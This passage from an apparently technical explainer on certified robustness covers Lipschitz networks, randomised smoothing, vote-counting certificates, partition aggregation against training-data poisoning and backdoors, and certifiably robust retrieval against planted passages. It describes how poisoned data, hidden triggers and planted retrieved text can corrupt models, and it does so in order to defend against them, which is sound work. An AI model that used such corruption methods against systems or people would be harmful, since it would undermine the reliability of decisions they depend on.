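*Lipschitz Thinking* compares an ordinary network with a 1-Lipschitz one on the same photograph. The ordinary network's logit margin was 10.2, but it fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of 0.24, more than three times that distance, even though this radius corresponds to a logit margin of only 0.34, a thirtieth of the ordinary network's.

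Researchers measure progress by certified accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly with a certificate for the stated distance. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the best recent results for such networks. The network keeps its weight matrices orthogonal throughout training, so they rotate or reflect their input without stretching it. It also replaces convolutions with shifts of the image's features. The largest version has about 2 billion parameters.

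| Images | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% | – |
| CIFAR100 | 63.6% | 55.2% | 28.3% | – |
| ImageNet, trained for a small radius | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – |
| ImageNet, trained for a large radius | 41.0% | – | – | 22.4% |

The ordinary networks in Bunzel's comparison typically reach about 83% on ImageNet, so even the version trained for a small radius loses about 26 points of clean accuracy. The certified distances, which limit the total length of the change, are also short. A distance of 36/255 is about 0.14, whereas changing every value in a CIFAR10 image by 8/255, as in the attacks on adversarially trained models, produces a change of length 1.74, about twelve times as long.

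The closest comparison between tested and proven robustness uses straight-line distance on CIFAR10. The best adversarially trained model kept 87.3% accuracy under attacks of length 0.5, while LipNeXt's certificates covered only 55.8% of images against attacks of length up to 0.42. Part of this gap consists of images whose classification no attack can change but which the bound can't certify. Another part is accuracy the network loses because its slope is limited. A better attack could also lower the 87.3%, but it can't weaken a valid certificate.

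A certified radius is only a lower bound on an input's distance to the decision boundary, so it may not rank decisions by their true distance. Ngnawé and colleagues note that bounding a model's Lipschitz constant doesn't make the model margin-consistent. In a 1-Lipschitz network, one input could be 0.2 from the boundary with a certified radius of 0.15, and another could be 0.5 away with a radius of 0.05.

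### The price of moving the boundary

Some loss of accuracy may be unavoidable. Zhang and colleagues, whose boundary susceptibility probability describes how many inputs lie near a boundary, prove how large the loss must be for a broad class of binary classification problems.

The argument concerns small pockets of inputs whose correct label differs from that of the inputs around them. For example, most complaints that mention a credit report might belong with credit reporting, except for a narrow group that belongs with debt collection. If a classifier keeps the pocket, every input within the attack radius r of the pocket's edges is open to attack, a loss of roughly r. A classifier that labels the pocket like its surroundings has no boundary there to attack, but it misclassifies the honest cases inside.

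When the probability of the right answer changes steadily across the edge, erasing a pocket of width h adds roughly h² to the classifier's error. Erasing a pocket 0.1 wide adds about 0.01, so it is better than keeping the pocket against an attack radius of 0.02 but worse against a radius of 0.001. More training data doesn't remove this tradeoff, and in the worst case the added error remains even if the classifier uses the exact true probabilities.

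Zhang and colleagues then limit how much ordinary accuracy the classifier may give up. If the limit is very tight, loosening it slightly hardly helps against attacks. Over a middle range, giving up more ordinary accuracy improves robustness somewhat, but beyond that range it doesn't help. For some attack radii, no method can achieve the best possible learning rates both on ordinary inputs and under attack.

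The conflict can still be mild. In their example with a single input variable, requiring the best ordinary rate multiplies the extra error under attack by about n^(1/24), where n is the number of training examples. For a million examples, that factor is 1.8, leaving aside constants that the theory doesn't fix. In a simulation with 400 examples, choosing a classifier's settings by its accuracy on attacked cases instead of clean ones reduced errors under attack and raised ordinary errors only modestly.

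LipNeXt's results on CIFAR10 show a similar pattern. When it was trained without generated images, quadrupling its parameters raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. AOL, an older design, had a higher certified accuracy at that distance, 49.0%, but a clean accuracy of only 71.6%.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing produces certificates without retraining or knowledge of the weights. The operator makes many copies of the input, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs the classifier on every copy and returns the most common answer.

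*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves that this answer can't change while the attacker's change is shorter than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here p_A is the probability that a noisy copy gets the leading answer, and p_B is the same probability for the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.1, the converted values are 1.28 and −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

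The formula again divides a margin by a sensitivity. The margin is the difference between the two converted probabilities, 2.56. Because the noise blurs the classifier's answers, this difference can shrink by at most 2/σ per unit of distance, which is 4 in this example. Dividing 2.56 by 4 gives a radius of 0.64. These two probabilities alone can't justify a larger one.

p_A and p_B are shares of answers under noise. A model that reports a probability of 0.9 for a clean complaint might give the same answer on all of its noisy copies or on half of them, so reported probabilities don't belong in the formula.

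The operator has to estimate the shares. According to *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021), the standard procedure has two stages:

1. Run the classifier on a first set of noisy copies to identify the leading answer.
2. Run it on a second, independent set and compute a value that p_A exceeds with high confidence, such as 99.9%. Treat all the remaining probability as belonging to the runner-up.

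If the value for p_A is too low to certify anything, the procedure abstains. Otherwise the certificate holds with the chosen confidence.

Certifying a large radius requires running the model on many copies. If all 100 copies in the second stage give the same answer, the operator can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p_A is above 0.933, which certifies a radius of 0.75 when σ is 0.5. If 1,000 copies all give the same answer, the certified radius rises to 1.23. But running a decision model 1,000 times per decision would eliminate most of its advantage in speed and cost.

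More noise doesn't always give a larger radius, because it also hides the evidence the classifier uses. If raising σ from 0.5 to 1.0 reduces p_A from 0.9 to 0.7 and raises p_B from 0.1 to 0.3, the radius falls from 0.64 to 0.52.

### Counting votes

A vote among separate sources gives a certificate that needs no measure of distance. Suppose a bank must decide whether to investigate a shop for fraud and has reports from 11 customers. It asks the model about each report in a separate call and counts eight answers of "investigate" and three of "don't investigate". The shop could bribe some customers to write whatever it wants.

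| Reports the shop controls | Votes to investigate | Votes not to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 3 |
| 1 | 7 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 |

Each report the shop takes over can move one vote from the leading answer to the other, which shrinks the margin by 2. The margin is 5 votes, and the shop can shift it by up to twice the number of reports it controls. Margin and input control are now both counted in votes, so the bank can compare them directly.

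In general, let a be the leader's votes, b the rival's votes and k the number of sources the attacker controls. The leader is certain to win if

a − k > b + k, or 2k < a − b

If 2k equals a − b, the attacker can force a tie, and the tie-breaking rule determines the outcome. If ties go to the leader, up to (a − b)/2 sources, rounded down, can be corrupted without changing the decision. If ties go to the rival, the limit is (a − b − 1)/2, rounded down. With 8 votes to 3, both limits are 2. With 8 to 4, they are 2 and 1. If there are more than two answers, the bank has to calculate the limit for each rival and use the smallest.

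The certificate also applies when the attack has already happened. Suppose the bank counts 8 to 3 and knows that the shop controls at most two reports. Had those reports been honest, the count would have been no closer than 6 to 5, so the decision would have been the same.

If the shop adds reports instead of taking over existing ones, each new report gives the rival one vote but takes none from the leader, so the shop needs five to force a tie and six to reverse the result. If anyone can submit any number of reports, the shop can overturn any lead.

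Voting works because it caps each source's influence. Suppose the bank added up log-odds instead. Ten honest reports might each favour an investigation by 1.0, while one persuasive report opposes it by 12. The total would be −2.0, so a single report would decide the case. In a vote, the same report would lose by 10 to 1. The Provenance Gate is stricter, since it gives an unauthorised source no vote, but voting lets the bank use outside reports when it can't tell which are honest.

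### Votes over training data and retrieved text

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) use vote counting to defend against poisoned training data. They split the data into separate parts, train a classifier on each and return the majority answer. An example that an attacker inserts or deletes affects only one part, so it can change only one vote. Altering an existing example counts as a deletion and an insertion.

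On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, at least half of the test images were certified against more than 500 inserted training images. On CIFAR10, a set of photographs, the number was nine. Surviving 500 insertions requires a lead of about 1,000 votes, so there must have been around 1,000 classifiers or more, each trained on roughly 60 or fewer of MNIST's 60,000 images. That can be enough to learn digits, but photographs are much harder to learn from so few examples.

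*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the certificates by using each part of the data to train several classifiers. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that both methods are within a constant factor of the best possible defence if the underlying classifiers learn from as few examples as possible. The argument depends on a conjecture that the paper doesn't prove in general.

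These certificates cover only attacks that poison the training data. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that this includes backdoors, where poisoned training makes the model respond to a hidden trigger in later inputs, but this assumes that the trigger has no effect without the poisoning. If a customer writes a misleading complaint, every classifier receives it, and it may change all their votes at once.

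For retrieved text, *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) has the language model answer the question separately from each passage or small group of passages. One planted passage can therefore corrupt its own group's answer but can't influence how the model reads the other groups. A program then combines the answers, either by their keywords or by the probabilities for each next word. The second method ignores passages from which the model would probably answer "I don't know", and it requires the most probable word to lead the runner-up by a set margin.

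*PRA-RAG* (2026), a recent successor, retrieves eight texts, draws several subsets of three and combines the results into one representation. In its default test, one of the eight texts is planted and appears in 21 of the 56 possible subsets (37.5%). With two planted texts, 36 of the 56 subsets (64%) would contain at least one. If a simple majority vote across the subsets decided the result, two planted texts could control it but one couldn't. When planted texts fill every retrieval place, as in some of MIRAGE's tests, no method of combining them can help.

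### Limits of certificates

A certificate covers only the kind of change it describes. A certificate for small pixel changes doesn't cover a rotated or recoloured image. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* cites an attack that reduced some image classifiers' accuracy on CIFAR10 to below 10% by shifting only hue and saturation.

An answer that is certified as stable can also be wrong. If the model misjudges the original input, a certificate can prove that it will make the same mistake on any input within the certified distance. An attacker who exceeds that distance may reach a wrong answer that has a large certificate of its own. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses the size of that certificate to measure the strength of an attack.

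The main difficulty with persuasive text is that the distance between the original and the altered text doesn't measure how much the change influences the decision. *Lipschitz Thinking* describes a way to certify text classifiers against a given number of inserted, deleted or replaced tokens. A certificate for three edits would cover a few typing errors, but adding a 25-token sentence counts as 25 edits whether the sentence is irrelevant or a forged review. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari measure distance by meaning instead, and their adjusted margin can yield a certificate against small rewordings. But the attacks that work best on decision models add arguments and false records rather than reword existing text.

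The software that issues certificates can also be wrong. Some programs estimate a network's Lipschitz constant by approaching the true value from below. If the true constant is 1.2 and the program stops at 1.0, it reports a radius of 0.24 when only 0.20 is justified. *Lipschitz Thinking* reports that researchers found exploitable flaws in one published certifier. In one demonstration, the certifier approved 98.42% of MNIST test images at a distance of 1.58, although attacks succeeded within that distance.

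Vote counts avoid the problem of distance because they allow for a corrupted source to contain anything the attacker wants, but they depend on a correct count of the sources an attacker can corrupt. If the shop's owner wrote three of the 11 reports under different names, one attacker controls three sources. Honest customers can also unknowingly share a source, for example if four of them repeat a claim that the shop posted in a forum. The bank should therefore count independent authors rather than documents, and merge reports that rely on the same claim into one vote.

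Voting on each document separately also misses facts that only the combined documents show. One document might show that a collector reported a debt in February, and another that the bank sold the debt to that collector in March. Each looks routine, but together they show that the collector reported a debt it didn't yet own. Even when a single document settles the case, ten uninformative ones can outvote it unless the model is allowed to abstain on them.

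Grouping documents recovers some of these connections but weakens the certificate. With 12 documents judged separately, a unanimous decision holds even if five are corrupted. With four groups of three, it holds only if the corrupted documents are all in one group, because two in different groups can force a tie. An operator can measure the loss in accuracy by running trusted cases with the documents judged separately, in groups, and in a single call that reads them all. If separating the documents sharply reduces accuracy, a vote would make the decision harder to manipulate but more often wrong.
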